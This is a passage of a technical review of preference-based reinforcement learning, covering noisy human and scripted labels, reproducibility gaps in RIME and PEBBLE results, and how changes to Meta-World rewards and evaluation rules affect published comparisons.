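In Knox and colleagues' experiments, regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did. Their task was delivering goods on a simple grid, where the best route is easy to see. Someone watching a Quadruped may not know how fast it could get up, so regret might describe human judgements less well there. Neither model has a comparable test on Meta-World or DM Control.

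### Why the wrong assumption can still work

If people do judge by regret, an agent trained with the usual reward model may still learn the right behaviour. Writing out the value of every state along the segment gives

−regret(A) = Σ [ r(t) + V*(s(t+1)) − V*(s(t)) ],

because each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. The right-hand side is an ordinary sum over steps. A reward model that adds up its outputs can therefore fit these labels by learning the term in brackets instead of r(t).

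That term is the true reward plus the change in value from one state to the next. Adding this change is called potential-based shaping, and it doesn't alter which behaviour is best. With a discount factor γ, the next state's value must be multiplied by γ. Shaping can also make learning easier, because the agent gets credit for reaching a good position before the reward arrives. With enough labels and a flexible enough network, a teacher who often contradicts the oracle could train an agent as well as the oracle does, or faster.

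This would be one way for the students' labels to differ greatly from the written reward and still be useful. It might also explain some cases where human labels beat scripted ones. In the racing game Enduro, the agent rarely passes another car by chance, so the score gives it little guidance. Christiano and colleagues found that people rewarded progress towards passing, and the resulting agent did better than one trained on the score.

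The same argument implies a possible problem early in training. The reward model has not yet learned how much reward a fall loses, so it may give clip C a high score, and RIME's filter may then reject a label that correctly ranks C lower. The students' labels worked well with RIME, so this problem does not always make training fail, but experiments with uniform noise do not test for it.

*Preference Transformer* (2023) drops the assumption that each step's reward depends only on that step. It processes the segment as a sequence, so a jump can earn more reward after a run-up than after a stumble. It also learns how much each step should count towards the choice between segments.

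PrefMMT, which also reads whole sequences, beat the simple step-by-step model on human labels in Yuan and colleagues' tests. This fits the idea that people judge steps in context. But PrefMMT is also a larger network with a different architecture, so it might have won even on scripted labels, where context doesn't affect the teacher's answers. Without a test of both models on scripted labels, the gap can't be treated as a measure of how people judge.

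### Changing the teacher instead of the model

People's judgements also depend on how researchers ask for them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to bring people's answers closer to a chosen preference model without changing what the people wanted. In one study, the researchers showed people the quantities the model uses, such as each segment's reward or regret. In another they trained people to apply the model, and in a third they reworded the question. All three approaches had significant effects.

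Researchers can show people the reward of each segment only if a reward function already exists, and then there is little need for the labels. Training people and rewording the question are more practical, since people could learn to apply a rule on a task with a known reward and then use it on a task without one, as a robot trainer would need them to do.

Christiano and colleagues' 2017 instructions already had some informal influence on whether contractors judged clips by regret or by summed reward. They told contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip and, for the video games, to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. The first rule discourages people from thinking about what happens after the clip, which pushes them from regret towards summed reward. But Christiano and colleagues also told contractors to treat an agent's play as average if it was already dead when the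 clip began. A dead agent earns no summed reward, which would usually be below average, so the contractors learned a mixture of the two models.

The RIME students had no such guidance. Their 40% disagreement and the contractors' much better results may therefore reflect the instructions as much as the people. A human error rate depends on the whole procedure, including the wording of the question, the length of the clips and the available answers, so it cannot be carried over to a different procedure.

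### Human traits missing from the usual protocols

The usual scripted teachers don't simulate fatigue. Christiano and colleagues did not report their contractors' accuracy over time, though a run could take up to five hours of labelling, long enough for accuracy to fall. The backflip experiment took each student about 20 minutes including the waits, so it reveals little about fatigue. A scripted teacher could imitate fatigue with an error rate that rises during a run, roughly the opposite of Stoc, whose errors are most common early on.

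People also learn during a session. Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to play each video game for five minutes before labelling, because newcomers often can't tell from short clips what a game is about. They also found that people needed a while to understand even a short clip, while for longer clips the time per label grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. This suggests that a person's first labels are less reliable than later ones, although nobody measured this in these experiments. Early errors would be especially harmful for RIME, which uses the first labels to judge the rest.

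There is better evidence that differences between people matter. When Yuan and colleagues drew their D4RL labels from more people, every model except PrefMoE did worse. The number of labelled pairs stayed the same, so the likely cause is that larger groups had more conflicting standards, unless the smaller groups happened to contain more careful people. A uniform error rate can't reproduce this effect, because two people with different standards disagree on some kinds of pair and agree on others.

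A person's standard can also change with the agent. MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) found that people's feedback on an action depends on how the learner currently behaves, so they may praise an action in a poor learner and criticise the same action in a good one. Comparisons avoid part of this problem, because both clips usually come from agents of similar skill. But a trainer may care about staying upright in the first hour and about an elegant gait in the third. PEBBLE keeps all the labels, so it would fit a single reward function to both standards. The thresholds of the Skip and Equal teachers move with the agent's performance, but they affect only when a teacher skips a query or declares a tie, not which segment it labels as better.

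Finally, the timing of human labels depends on when people are available. In the experiments in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, scripted labels arrived immediately after each round of training, while people labelled about every six hours, or once every 12 rounds. Christiano and colleagues suspected that uneven labelling concentrated too many labels on narrow parts of the agent's behaviour. Such concentration can lower performance even if every label is correct, so an experimenter who compares only error rates would miss it.

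### What carries over to people

Scripted experiments show how a method should perform with people who make the same kind of errors at the same rate. If RIME fails on Cheetah-run when a program reverses 40% of labels at random, it should also fail when a person does so. But the backflip result shows that knowing people disagree with a reward 40% of the time isn't enough to predict failure.

Rankings of methods transfer less reliably from scripted to human labels. RIME beat PEBBLE with both scripted errors and the students' labels. With human labels on Meta-World, though, the adapted RIME was no better than a simple reward model. The offline setting may explain this, but the result shows that an advantage under uniform noise doesn't guarantee one with human labels.

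Cheng and colleagues argue that a method which works with several kinds of scripted teacher has a better chance with people. They tested RIME and PEBBLE with four B-Pref teachers besides Mistake, in five runs each:

| Task and method | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk, PEBBLE | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 |
| Walker-walk, RIME | 959 | 955 | 951 | 952 |
| Quadruped-walk, PEBBLE | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 |
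| Quadruped-walk, RIME | 678 | 784 | 756 | 688 |
| Hammer, PEBBLE | 37% | 53% | 55% | 48% |
| Hammer, RIME | 56% | 54% | 55% | 71% |

On Button Press, both methods succeeded almost every time with all four teachers. Across the comparison, only PEBBLE on Walker-walk with Myopic scored much lower than with the oracle, and its results there varied widely between runs. Labels from Equal, Skip and Myopic were therefore almost as easy to learn from as perfect labels. Success with all three provides little evidence beyond success with the oracle, and almost none about how well a method would learn from a person with a different standard.

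A low return also does not necessarily mean that human labels taught the agent badly. If a trainer prefers a Walker that uses both legs, the agent may get a lower return by doing what the trainer wanted. Experimenters can check this by showing people clips of the final agents and asking which they prefer, without saying how each agent was trained.

Scripted tests would be more realistic if experimenters measured human errors before simulating them. At four seconds per label, a person can answer 300 queries in 20 minutes. If several people label the same pairs, and some pairs appear twice, an experimenter can estimate how often people make mistakes, how errors depend on the gap between segments, and how much people differ. The experimenter could then use a scripted teacher with those properties in hundreds of experiments. On clear pairs, this teacher would still prefer the segment with the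 higher written reward, so if people consistently prefer the other segment, the experimenter would have to rewrite the reward first.

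## One method and task, two sets of results

Even when labels are reversed at random, two groups have measured very different scores for the same method on the same task. On Walker-walk with 1,000 labels, 30% of them reversed, Cheng and colleagues measured an average return of 741 for RIME, the filtering method they designed for such errors. Li and colleagues, who later used RIME to compare types of label error, measured 363.

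The table shows average returns from both groups under uniform noise. Both groups used 1,000 labels on Walker and Cheetah, and 4,000 on Quadruped. Each average comes from five runs.

| Task and error rate | RIME, Cheng and colleagues | RIME, Li and colleagues | PEBBLE, Cheng and colleagues | PEBBLE, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 20% | 894 | 633 | 656 | 563 |
| Walker, 30% | 741 | 363 | 431 | 535 |
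| Walker, 40% | 498 | 120 | – | 127 |
| Quadruped, 20% | 477 | 328 | 212 | 175 |
| Quadruped, 30% | 301 | 313 | 165 | 130 |
| Cheetah, 40% | 247 | 309 | – | 234 |

The large gaps are all in RIME's Walker scores. PEBBLE, which has no filter, has Walker scores that differ by about 100 points between the groups, once in each direction, and both differences are smaller than their standard errors. A problem with the simulator, the teacher or the basic learning algorithm would probably have changed PEBBLE's scores too. Li and colleagues' RIME scores are not lower on every task, since they obtained the higher return on Cheetah at 40% errors. The cause is therefore probably something that affects RIME, and affects it most on Walker.

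The gap changes which method looks better. With a 30% error rate on Walker, RIME led PEBBLE by 310 points in one paper and trailed it by 172 in the other. The 172-point deficit is hard to reconcile with a 310-point lead, but it is only 1.2 times its standard error, so it doesn't show that PEBBLE is better.

### Could the gap be chance?

Runs of the same method differ because random numbers set the networks' starting weights and influence the agent's actions. In both groups' tables, the number after the ± sign is the standard deviation, which measures how far single runs typically lie from their average. The standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by √n for n runs, measures how far their average is likely to be from the true average. RIME's five runs average 363 with a standard deviation of 177, so the standard error is 177/√5 ≈ 79.

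Cheng and colleagues shade one standard deviation around their learning curves, while Li and colleagues shade one standard error, and the two are easy to confuse when comparing plots. With five runs, a standard deviation band is 2.2 times as wide as a standard error band for the same results.

The published figures are enough to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the gap at 30% errors:

1. The gap is 741 − 363 = 378.
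2. The standard errors of the two averages are 139/√5 ≈ 62 and 177/√5 ≈ 79.
3. The standard error of the gap is √(62² + 79²) ≈ 101.
4. With many runs, the interval would extend 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so Welch's method, which allows for this, uses 2.33 here. That is 235 points.

The interval therefore runs from about 140 to 610. The same calculation gives the other rows of the next table.

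| Task and error rate | RIME's return: first group minus second | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, 20% | 261 | 70 to 450 |
| Walker, 30% | 378 | 140 to 610 |
| Quadruped, 20% | 149 | −80 to 380 |
| Quadruped, 30% | −12 | −290 to 260 |

Both Walker intervals exclude zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the differences. Neither group states whether it calculated standard deviations by dividing by n or by n − 1. If both divided by n, the interval at 30% errors widens to about 120 to 640, which still excludes zero.

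The main experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports this conclusion, because it used ten runs at each of five error rates from 10% to 30%. RIME averaged 838 on Walker across all five rates. In the runs by Li and colleagues, RIME exceeded that average only at a 10% error rate, where it averaged 848.

The averages on Quadruped at 30% errors are almost equal, at 301 and 313, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. The interval also includes true differences of more than 250 points in either direction, and two experiments this variable can easily produce similar averages by chance.

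### What differed between the experiments

The settings that both groups published for RIME on Walker mostly match.

| Setting | Cheng and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels per run | 500 or 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Steps between rounds of queries | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Exploration before the first query | 9,000 steps | 9,000 steps |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Segment length | 50 steps | 50 steps |
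| Choice of queries | Disagreement between reward models | Not stated |
| Filter settings | Stated | Not stated |
| What the teacher compares | Summed reward of each segment | "Episodic returns" |

Li and colleagues don't state the segment length, but the network they used to compress Walker segments takes 1,500 numbers as input. Each Walker step has 30 numbers (24 observed numbers and 6 control signals), which implies 50 steps per segment.

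The filter settings are the most plausible cause of the gap, though neither paper confirms this. Li and colleagues write that they followed RIME's settings "with task-specific adjustments", but they don't list the values that control the filter. RIME's return on Walker is sensitive to these values. At 30% errors, it ranged from 98 to 468 across the fixed thresholds that Cheng and colleagues tried, and the disputed 363 falls within that range.

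One setting would be particularly easy to get wrong. The multiple that sets the threshold's allowance for unfamiliar behaviour falls from 3 to 1, by 1/30 per training pass on DM Control and by 1/300 on Meta-World. At the DM Control rate, it should reach 1 after 60 of the about 150 to 200 passes in a Walker run. At the Meta-World rate, it would still be at least 2.3 at the end, and the filter would accept many more wrong labels. But this mistake would also affect Quadruped and Cheetah, where the gaps are smaller or reversed, so it is only a possibility to test.

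The query selection rule may also have differed. Li and colleagues list four rules that their program offers but don't say which one they used. A different rule would also have changed PEBBLE's queries, so PEBBLE's similar scores count against this explanation. The scores don't rule it out, because a filter that depends on the reward model's predictions may be more sensitive than PEBBLE to the choice of pairs.

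The description of the teacher is ambiguous too. If "episodic returns" means the return of the whole episode, a segment could win a comparison because of something that happened outside it. Li and colleagues' formula for a return also includes a discount factor, but they don't give its value. Unless it is 1, early steps would count more than late ones, whereas B-Pref's Myopic teacher gives more weight to late steps.

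Neither group's settings tables include the total training length or the simulator version. The most direct way to find the cause would be to rerun RIME's public code with the printed settings and then change one setting at a time. If the program also recorded the shares of correct and wrong labels that the filter accepted, a few runs might be enough.

### Budgets that grow with the error rate

The two groups' results at 10% errors, 909 and 848, are not directly comparable because RIME had 500 labels in the first case and 1,000 in the second. In their main experiment, Cheng and colleagues doubled every task's feedback budget once the error rate reached 20%, and doubled Hammer's again at 30%. Li and colleagues kept each task's budget constant.

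| Task | Labels below 20% errors | Labels at 20% and 25% | Labels at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk, Cheetah-run | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Quadruped-walk | 2,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Button Press, Sweep Into | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Hammer | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |

Comparing methods at the same error rate is still fair, since they all had the same budget. But the drop in a method's score from one error rate to the next understates the damage from wrong labels, because the extra labels offset some of it.

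The 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule shows how large this effect could be. Under this rule, a label is worth 0.64 of a correct one at a 10% error rate and 0.16 at 30%, so Hammer's 20,000 labels at 10% errors and its 80,000 labels at 30% are each worth 12,800 correct ones. The Hammer results therefore compare error rates at roughly constant information. They don't show what happens when a teacher with a fixed amount of time makes more mistakes.

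Cheng and colleagues answered that second question in a separate experiment with fixed budgets, running each condition five times.

| Task and labels | Method | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | RIME | 909 | 806 | 493 |
| | PEBBLE | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | RIME | 484 | 400 | 117 |
| | PEBBLE | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| Button Press, 10,000 | RIME | almost 100% | 92% | 39% |
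| | PEBBLE | 93% | 22% | 18% |
| Hammer, 20,000 | RIME | 47% | 41% | 2% |
| | PEBBLE | 37% | 20% | 16% |

RIME's return on Walker falls by 416 points when the error rate rises from 10% to 30% and the budget stays at 500 labels. It falls by only 168 points when the budget is doubled to 1,000 labels at the 30% error rate. On Button Press, the drop is 61 percentage points with a fixed budget and 20 with the larger one.

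Under the fixed budgets and a 30% error rate, RIME did no better than PEBBLE on Quadruped and succeeded less often on Hammer. With Hammer's full budget and the same error rate, RIME succeeded 59% of the time and PEBBLE 9%. RIME's large lead on Hammer therefore depends on having far more labels, perhaps because its filter needs a reasonably accurate reward model to recognise errors.

The next table shows what doubling the budget achieved on the other three tasks.

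| Task and error rate | RIME | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, 20% | 806 → 894 | 490 → 656 |
| Walker, 30% | 493 → 741 | 230 → 431 |
| Quadruped, 20% | 400 → 477 | 171 → 212 |
| Quadruped, 30% | 117 → 301 | 125 → 165 |
| Button Press, 20% | 92% → 93% | 22% → 26% |
| Button Press, 30% | 39% → 80% | 18% → 22% |

RIME gained most at 30% errors, while PEBBLE made a large gain only on Walker. In five of the six rows, RIME with the smaller budget beat PEBBLE with the larger one. This is good evidence that the filter makes better use of labels when there are enough of them.

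The table also shows a likely mismatch in the comparison between RIME and standard remedies for noisy labels. In that comparison, Cheng and colleagues list PEBBLE's Quadruped return as 125, its score with 2,000 labels, next to RIME's 301 with 4,000. PEBBLE scored 165 with 4,000 labels, so RIME remains well ahead, but by 136 points rather than 176.

### Segment length, exploration and tuning

The amount of behaviour covered by a label depends on segment length. On Meta-World, Lee and colleagues list segments of 25 steps, while Cheng and colleagues list 50 steps for every task. Each label compares two segments, so a budget of 10,000 labels covers up to half a million steps in the first case and up to a million in the second. Longer segments give the teacher more to judge, but the reward model must then divide credit among more steps.

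Segment length also affects which labels RIME's filter rejects. Suppose the reward model gives one segment 0.04 more reward per step than the other, and the teacher's label favours the worse one. With 25 steps, the summed rewards differ by 1 and the wrong label's loss is 1.31. With 50 steps, they differ by 2 and the loss is 2.13. A threshold of 1.5 would accept the wrong label in the first case and reject it in the second, although the reward model is equally good in both.

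The length of the exploration phase also varies. Lee and colleagues used 10,000 steps for PEBBLE. Cheng and colleagues list 9,000 for most tasks, but deliberately used only 2,000 for RIME on Cheetah. They give no such exception for the other methods, which apparently explored for 9,000 steps on that task. The difference between 10,000 and 9,000 may arise because one group counted an initial period of random actions and the other didn't.

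Tuning can favour a competitor too. Lee and colleagues tuned every method separately on each task. Cheng and colleagues mostly gave RIME's competitors PEBBLE's settings, but for RUNE they tried three values of one setting on each task and reported the best result. Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even if the values are equally good. With three such values, five runs each and a standard deviation of 180, the winner's average would be about 68 points too high. Fresh runs with the chosen value would remove this bias, but Cheng and colleagues don't mention any.

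RIME used the same threshold for reversing labels on all tasks, even though a higher one would have improved its Walker score. It varied only one filter setting, the rate at which the allowance for unfamiliar behaviour shrinks, and set that once for each collection of tasks rather than for each task. This limited tuning makes the comparison more convincing, but it doesn't show how much the other methods would have gained from the same tuning.

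### What averages can hide

Cheng and colleagues summarise their main experiment with one average and one standard deviation per task and method, calculated over all five error rates and ten runs. These standard deviations include differences between error rates as well as variation between runs. A method that scored exactly 900, 800, 700, 600 and 500 at the five error rates in every run would still have a pooled standard deviation of about 140. Dividing this by √50 to get a standard error would be a mistake, because the error rates are fixed conditions, not random draws.

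The pooled averages also don't fit well with the five-run results for PEBBLE. On Walker, RIME's pooled lead over PEBBLE is 146 points across five error rates. In the five-run results with the same budgets, its lead is 160 points at 10% errors, 238 at 20% and 310 at 30%. Its lead at the other two rates would have to average only about 10 points to bring the overall average down to 146. More likely, PEBBLE did better in the ten-run experiment than in the five-run ones, which would mean that the five-run experiments exaggerate RIME's advantage on Walker.

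Confidence intervals based on a standard deviation can be misleading when scores fall into two groups. On Hammer with 20,000 labels and 20% errors, RIME succeeded 41.2% of the time, with a standard deviation of 48.0. Two runs at 100% and three at 2% would give these figures if the standard deviation was calculated by dividing by n, yet none of those runs would be close to the average. The usual 95% interval for the average would run from −18% to 101%, which includes impossible success rates.

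Lee and colleagues handled such cases with interquartile means and bootstrap intervals, following *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* by Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021). The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores. To find its interval for ten runs, a computer draws ten scores at random from those runs, allowing repeats, and calculates the interquartile mean of the draw. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. When the runs come from several tasks, a stratified bootstrap draws separately within each task, so every draw keeps the tasks in their original proportions.

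The bootstrap doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve, and it never produces a success rate below zero. But it can't make up for a lack of runs. For an ordinary average of five runs, the bootstrap interval is typically about a third narrower than the t-based interval, and so overstates precision. The bootstrap also requires the score of every run. The tables in both papers contain only averages and standard deviations, so readers can't use them to calculate a bootstrap interval for the Walker gap.

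### A protocol for a fair test

A test that avoids these problems could compare PEBBLE, RIME and one other method on three tasks.

1. **Fix the budgets.** Run every method with two budgets, such as 500 and 1,000 labels on Walker, and use both at every error rate. The results then show separately what errors cost and what extra labels repair.

2. **Include both ends of the scale.** Use error rates of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. The score at 0% shows how good the method is with correct labels. At 50%, the labels contain no information, so that score shows what the agent achieves without them.

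3. **Tune every method equally.** Allow each method the same number of trial settings, for example ten, and choose between them with runs that don't count towards the final result. The choice should depend on something a robot trainer could measure, such as how well the reward model predicts labels set aside from training. This works even if those labels contain uniform noise. A model that agrees with the oracle on a share a of pairs agrees with the noisy labels on an expected share of ε + (1 − 2ε) · a, so the better model still tends to score higher. The labels set aside should count towards the budget.

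4. **Pair the runs.** Run 7 of every method should start with the same random seed, and where possible with the same recorded exploration. The methods will soon produce different segments, so they can't share the labels themselves. They can share the positions of the errors, however, so that if the program reverses the 3rd, 8th and 15th labels in run 7 of PEBBLE, it does the same in run 7 of RIME.

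5. **Analyse the differences within pairs.** Subtract PEBBLE's score from RIME's in each pair, then calculate the average difference and its interval. With 16 runs and a standard deviation of 160 for each method, unpaired scores give the difference a standard error of 57. If pairing produces a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, this falls to 40. Small differences early in training can grow quickly, so the correlation may turn out to be close to zero. Pairing would then bring little benefit, but it would also do little harm.

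6. **Report each error rate separately.** For each one, give the average, the interquartile mean, their intervals and the number of runs that failed completely. The experimenters should decide in advance which score counts, for example the average of the last ten test episodes after a fixed number of steps.

7. **Release the records.** These should include each run's score and seed, all the settings, the software versions, and every query with its segments, the oracle's answer and the label the method received. For RIME, the program should also record which labels the filter accepted, set aside or reversed at each update. Other researchers could then check the actual error rate and see whether a low score came from the filter.

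If the standard deviation is 160 points and the runs are not paired, 16 runs per condition would give about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 160 points between two methods. Detecting a difference of 100 points would take about 40 runs per condition. Five runs are enough only for differences of around 300 points.

Three methods, three tasks, two budgets and five error rates, with 16 runs of each combination, make 1,440 training runs, not counting tuning. Cheng and colleagues ran 1,500 for the preference-based methods in their main comparison, which covered five methods and six tasks with ten runs per condition.

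## Meta-World tasks that share a name but differ

Meta-World's reward functions have changed while most of its task names stayed the same, so two groups can use the same settings for a method and still train it on different tasks. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) describe these changes in *Meta-World+*. They also reran several methods on the old and new rewards and found that published comparisons had mixed the two.

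### Two sets of rewards

The original rewards, now called V1, all derive from one function for picking up an object and placing it behind a wall. That function rewards a fixed sequence of steps, in which the arm moves the open gripper above the object, lowers and closes the gripper, lifts the object high enough to clear any wall, moves it above the target and lowers it. For other tasks, the designers removed the unneeded steps. On some tasks, an agent could optimise the resulting reward and still rarely succeed.

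The V2 rewards are 50 mostly separate functions. Each combines several conditions, such as the gripper being close to the object. A condition's value rises towards 1 as the arm comes closer to satisfying it, and the function multiplies the combined value by 10. The designers wanted to avoid dictating how the arm moves, for example by requiring it to lift to avoid obstacles.

The V1 and V2 rewards also differ in scale. On the pick-and-place task, the V1 reward ranges from slightly below zero to about 1,200 per step, and the V2 reward from 0 to 10.

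The Meta-World team added V2 to the public code in March 2021 but didn't officially announce it until later, so anyone who installed the latest code in between got the new rewards and could easily have missed the switch. The team also made every task look more realistic, which matters when the teacher is a person or a vision-language model.

### The same methods on both rewards

McLean and colleagues mainly studied multi-task learning, in which one agent learns 10 tasks (MT10) or 50 tasks (MT50). The table shows success rates for three network designs that share knowledge between tasks. The published scores come from the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE. The rerun scores come from ten runs per condition.

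| Method | Reward behind the published score | MT10: published | Rerun, V1 | Rerun, V2 | MT50: published | Rerun, V1 | Rerun, V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft modularisation | V1 | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% | 61.0% | 60.6% | 65.8% |
| PaCo | V2 | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% | 57.3% | 18.6% | 58.4% |
| MOORE | V2 | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% | 72.9% | 61.2% | 65.3% |

Soft modularisation had the lowest published MT10 score of the three methods, 17 percentage points behind MOORE, because its score was from V1 and the others' were from V2. When all three used V2, it had the highest score.

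The MT50 ranking is less certain. In the table, MOORE is level with soft modularisation under V2, but elsewhere in the same paper McLean and colleagues report 72.0% for their own MOORE runs with V2, which would put it ahead. They also failed to reproduce a published MT10 result of 90% for another method, PCGrad, and measured 70.5%. They suspect the original result came from a version of Meta-World that is no longer available.

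They attribute the lower V1 scores to the critic, which has to estimate future rewards of very different sizes for different tasks. PEBBLE's agent largely avoids this problem because its learned rewards always lie between −1 and 1. But a new reward still affects PEBBLE through the labels.

### How a new reward changes the labels

In ordinary reinforcement learning, changing a task's reward function changes what the agent learns and how easily it learns. With a scripted teacher, it also changes the teacher's answers to preference queries.

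In a hypothetical example, an arm has to move a block to a target. Let h be the block's height divided by a safe carrying height, and p the fraction of the distance to the target it has covered. A staged reward gives 100 · (h + p) per step, so it rewards lifting, as the V1 sequence did. A progress reward gives 10 · p per step and does not depend on how the block travels. The table shows four 25-step segments in which h and p stay constant.

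| Segment | h | p | Sum, staged reward | Sum, progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: holds the block high, far from the target | 1 | 0.10 | 2,750 | 25 |
| B: holds the block on the table, nearer the target | 0 | 0.60 | 1,500 | 150 |
| C: like B, but slightly farther from the target | 0 | 0.59 | 1,475 | 147.5 |
| D: like B, but holds the block high | 1 | 0.60 | 4,000 | 150 |

Three of B-Pref's teachers now respond differently to the same segments:

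| Teacher and query | Staged reward | Progress reward |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, A or B | A | B |
| Equal, B or D | D | Tie |
| Stoc with β = 1, B or C | Wrong about once in 70 billion queries | Wrong 7.6% of the time |

The reversal in the oracle's label matters most, because each label is correct under the reward that produced it. A saved set of "error-free" labels is therefore error-free only for the version of the reward used to make it. If a researcher saved oracle labels made with the staged reward and checked them against the progress reward, the label for A and B would count as wrong.

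Stoc's change comes from the reward scale, and the real rewards differ in scale even more than these two. If two 25-step pick-and-place segments differ by 0.1% of the maximum reward at every step, Stoc picks the wrong one 44% of the time with V2 and almost never with V1. A V1 test with β = 1 would therefore be close to a test with an oracle.

Another problem with V1 is that its reward functions record whether the gripper has already closed on the object, so the same state and action can earn different rewards. A reward model whose only inputs are the current state and action cannot learn this difference. Two segments with identical states and actions can receive opposite labels when each is compared with the same third segment, even if an oracle provides the labels. The V2 rewards don't depend on earlier steps.

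### The task variant in CPL and PAWS

Hiding the target from the agent can cause the same kind of contradiction. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier work, including PEBBLE, moved the target at random without showing it to the agent. Pushing an object to the left may then be correct in one episode and wrong in the next. The scripted teacher's labels depend on the target's position through the reward function, but the reward model isn't given that position. Some correct labels will therefore look like mistakes, and a filter such as RIME's might reject them. The effect should be small when the agent can see an object that reveals the target, such as the button it has to press.

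Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) trains a policy directly on preferences, without a reward model. The CPL paper labels segments by regret, which is difficult to estimate if the state omits the target, so the paper changes the tasks.

| Feature | Meta-World's default, according to Hejna and colleagues | CPL's variant |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Hidden from the agent | Random and visible |
| Arm's starting position | Not randomised | Random |
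| Record of the arm's previous position | Included in V2 | Removed |

*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) uses the same variant. The method learns from fixed recordings by estimating how good the actions in each segment are, then training the policy to imitate the better segments more strongly. Only the random arm position and the missing history are in the main text, and the changes to the target are in the appendix.

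With 500 labels, PAWS succeeded 74% of the time on Sweep Into. RIME averaged 52% on a task of that name with at least 10,000 labels, 10% to 30% of them reversed. It would be wrong to conclude that PAWS needs a twentieth of the labels, for several reasons:

- **Task.** A random arm position probably makes the task harder and a visible target probably makes it easier, so it is unclear which method had the easier version.
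- **Recordings.** A quarter of PAWS's data came from a policy that succeeded 97% of the time. Behaviour cloning alone already reached 58%. RIME's agent had to discover the behaviour itself.
- **Labels.** The PAWS teacher prefers the segment whose actions the best recorded policy would have been more likely to take. The reward still matters, because it was used to train that policy, but the teacher doesn't add up rewards.
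- **Scoring.** Taranovic and colleagues report the peak of a smoothed learning curve, which can be higher than the final score.

The comparisons within the PAWS paper don't have this problem, since every method used the same tasks and data. With 500 labels, PAWS averaged 78% over ten tasks, compared with 73.5% for Preference Transformer, the best earlier method.

Even within one paper, the same task name can cover different data. Taranovic and colleagues also asked ten people to label 50 pairs each for Button Press and Door Open. On Button Press, PAWS scored about 25 percentage points lower with human labels than with 50 scripted labels. Behaviour cloning also fell on that task, from 69% to 45%, but rose on Door Open from 48% to 74%. The recordings probably differed between the two tests, so the drop on Button Press doesn't measure how good the human labels were.

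### When an episode counts as a success

The Farama Foundation, which now maintains Meta-World, counts an episode as successful if the arm meets the success condition at any step. This rule, set out in the foundation's *Evaluation*, goes back to the original benchmark. *Chunking the Critic* (2025) is stricter and requires the condition to hold at the final step. If an arm pushes a puck onto the target in 80 of 100 episodes, but the puck has slid off by the final step in 25 of those, the success rate is 80% under the first rule and 55% under the second.

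The choice of test results matters too. According to *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), the original Meta-World paper reported the maximum success rate for each task in its multi-task experiments, rather than the average. Suppose two runs score as follows at three points in training:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Run 2 | 80% | 50% | 70% |
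| Average | 70% | 70% | 65% |

The final score is 65%. The peak of the average curve, which Hejna and colleagues use after smoothing, is 70%. Averaging each run's best test gives 85%. Hejna and colleagues consider this method too optimistic because lucky tests raise the score.

Using the return instead of the success rate would not solve the problem. Taranovic and colleagues recorded the following results for policies saved during training:

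| Task | Policy | Return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window Close | Saved after 70,000 steps | 669 | 48% |
| Window Close | Saved after 80,000 steps | 906 | 14% |
| Drawer Open | Saved after 210,000 steps | 1,279 | 8% |
| Drawer Open | Best policy | 1,786 | 91% |

On Window Close, the policy with the higher return succeeded much less often, possibly because the arm often stops just short of closing the window and collects a high reward for staying there. An oracle would tend to prefer segments from this policy, although the experimenter wants the window closed. On Drawer Open, one policy earned 72% of the best policy's return while almost never opening the drawer fully.

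Returns also depend on when an episode ends. The Farama Foundation's evaluation procedure stops an episode as soon as the arm succeeds. An arm that earns 5 per step and succeeds after 100 steps gets a return of 500, while one that earns 3 per step for 500 steps without succeeding gets 1,500. Li and colleagues' Meta-World returns for RIME therefore can't be compared with those in the PAWS paper, even on tasks with the same name.

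### Has DM Control changed too?

The published descriptions of DM Control show no comparable change. The 2018 and 2020 papers give the same reward range and episode length, though this doesn't rule out smaller changes to individual tasks or the physics simulation.

B-Pref's code doesn't fix a Meta-World version, but it includes a copy of DM Control, so everyone who uses the code as published gets the same locomotion tasks. This copy is customised, so its results may not exactly match those from the official release.

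Readers are more likely to confuse DM Control's tasks with those in Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI Gym, because the robots are similar. The PAWS paper tests locomotion on Gymnasium's HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper and Ant, while Li and colleagues use the name HalfCheetah for DM Control's Cheetah-run. PAWS reached a return of 1,483 on HalfCheetah in 250-step episodes, but a return on Cheetah-run can't exceed 1,000. Gymnasium at least marks major changes with version numbers, as Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* explains.

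### What a paper should report

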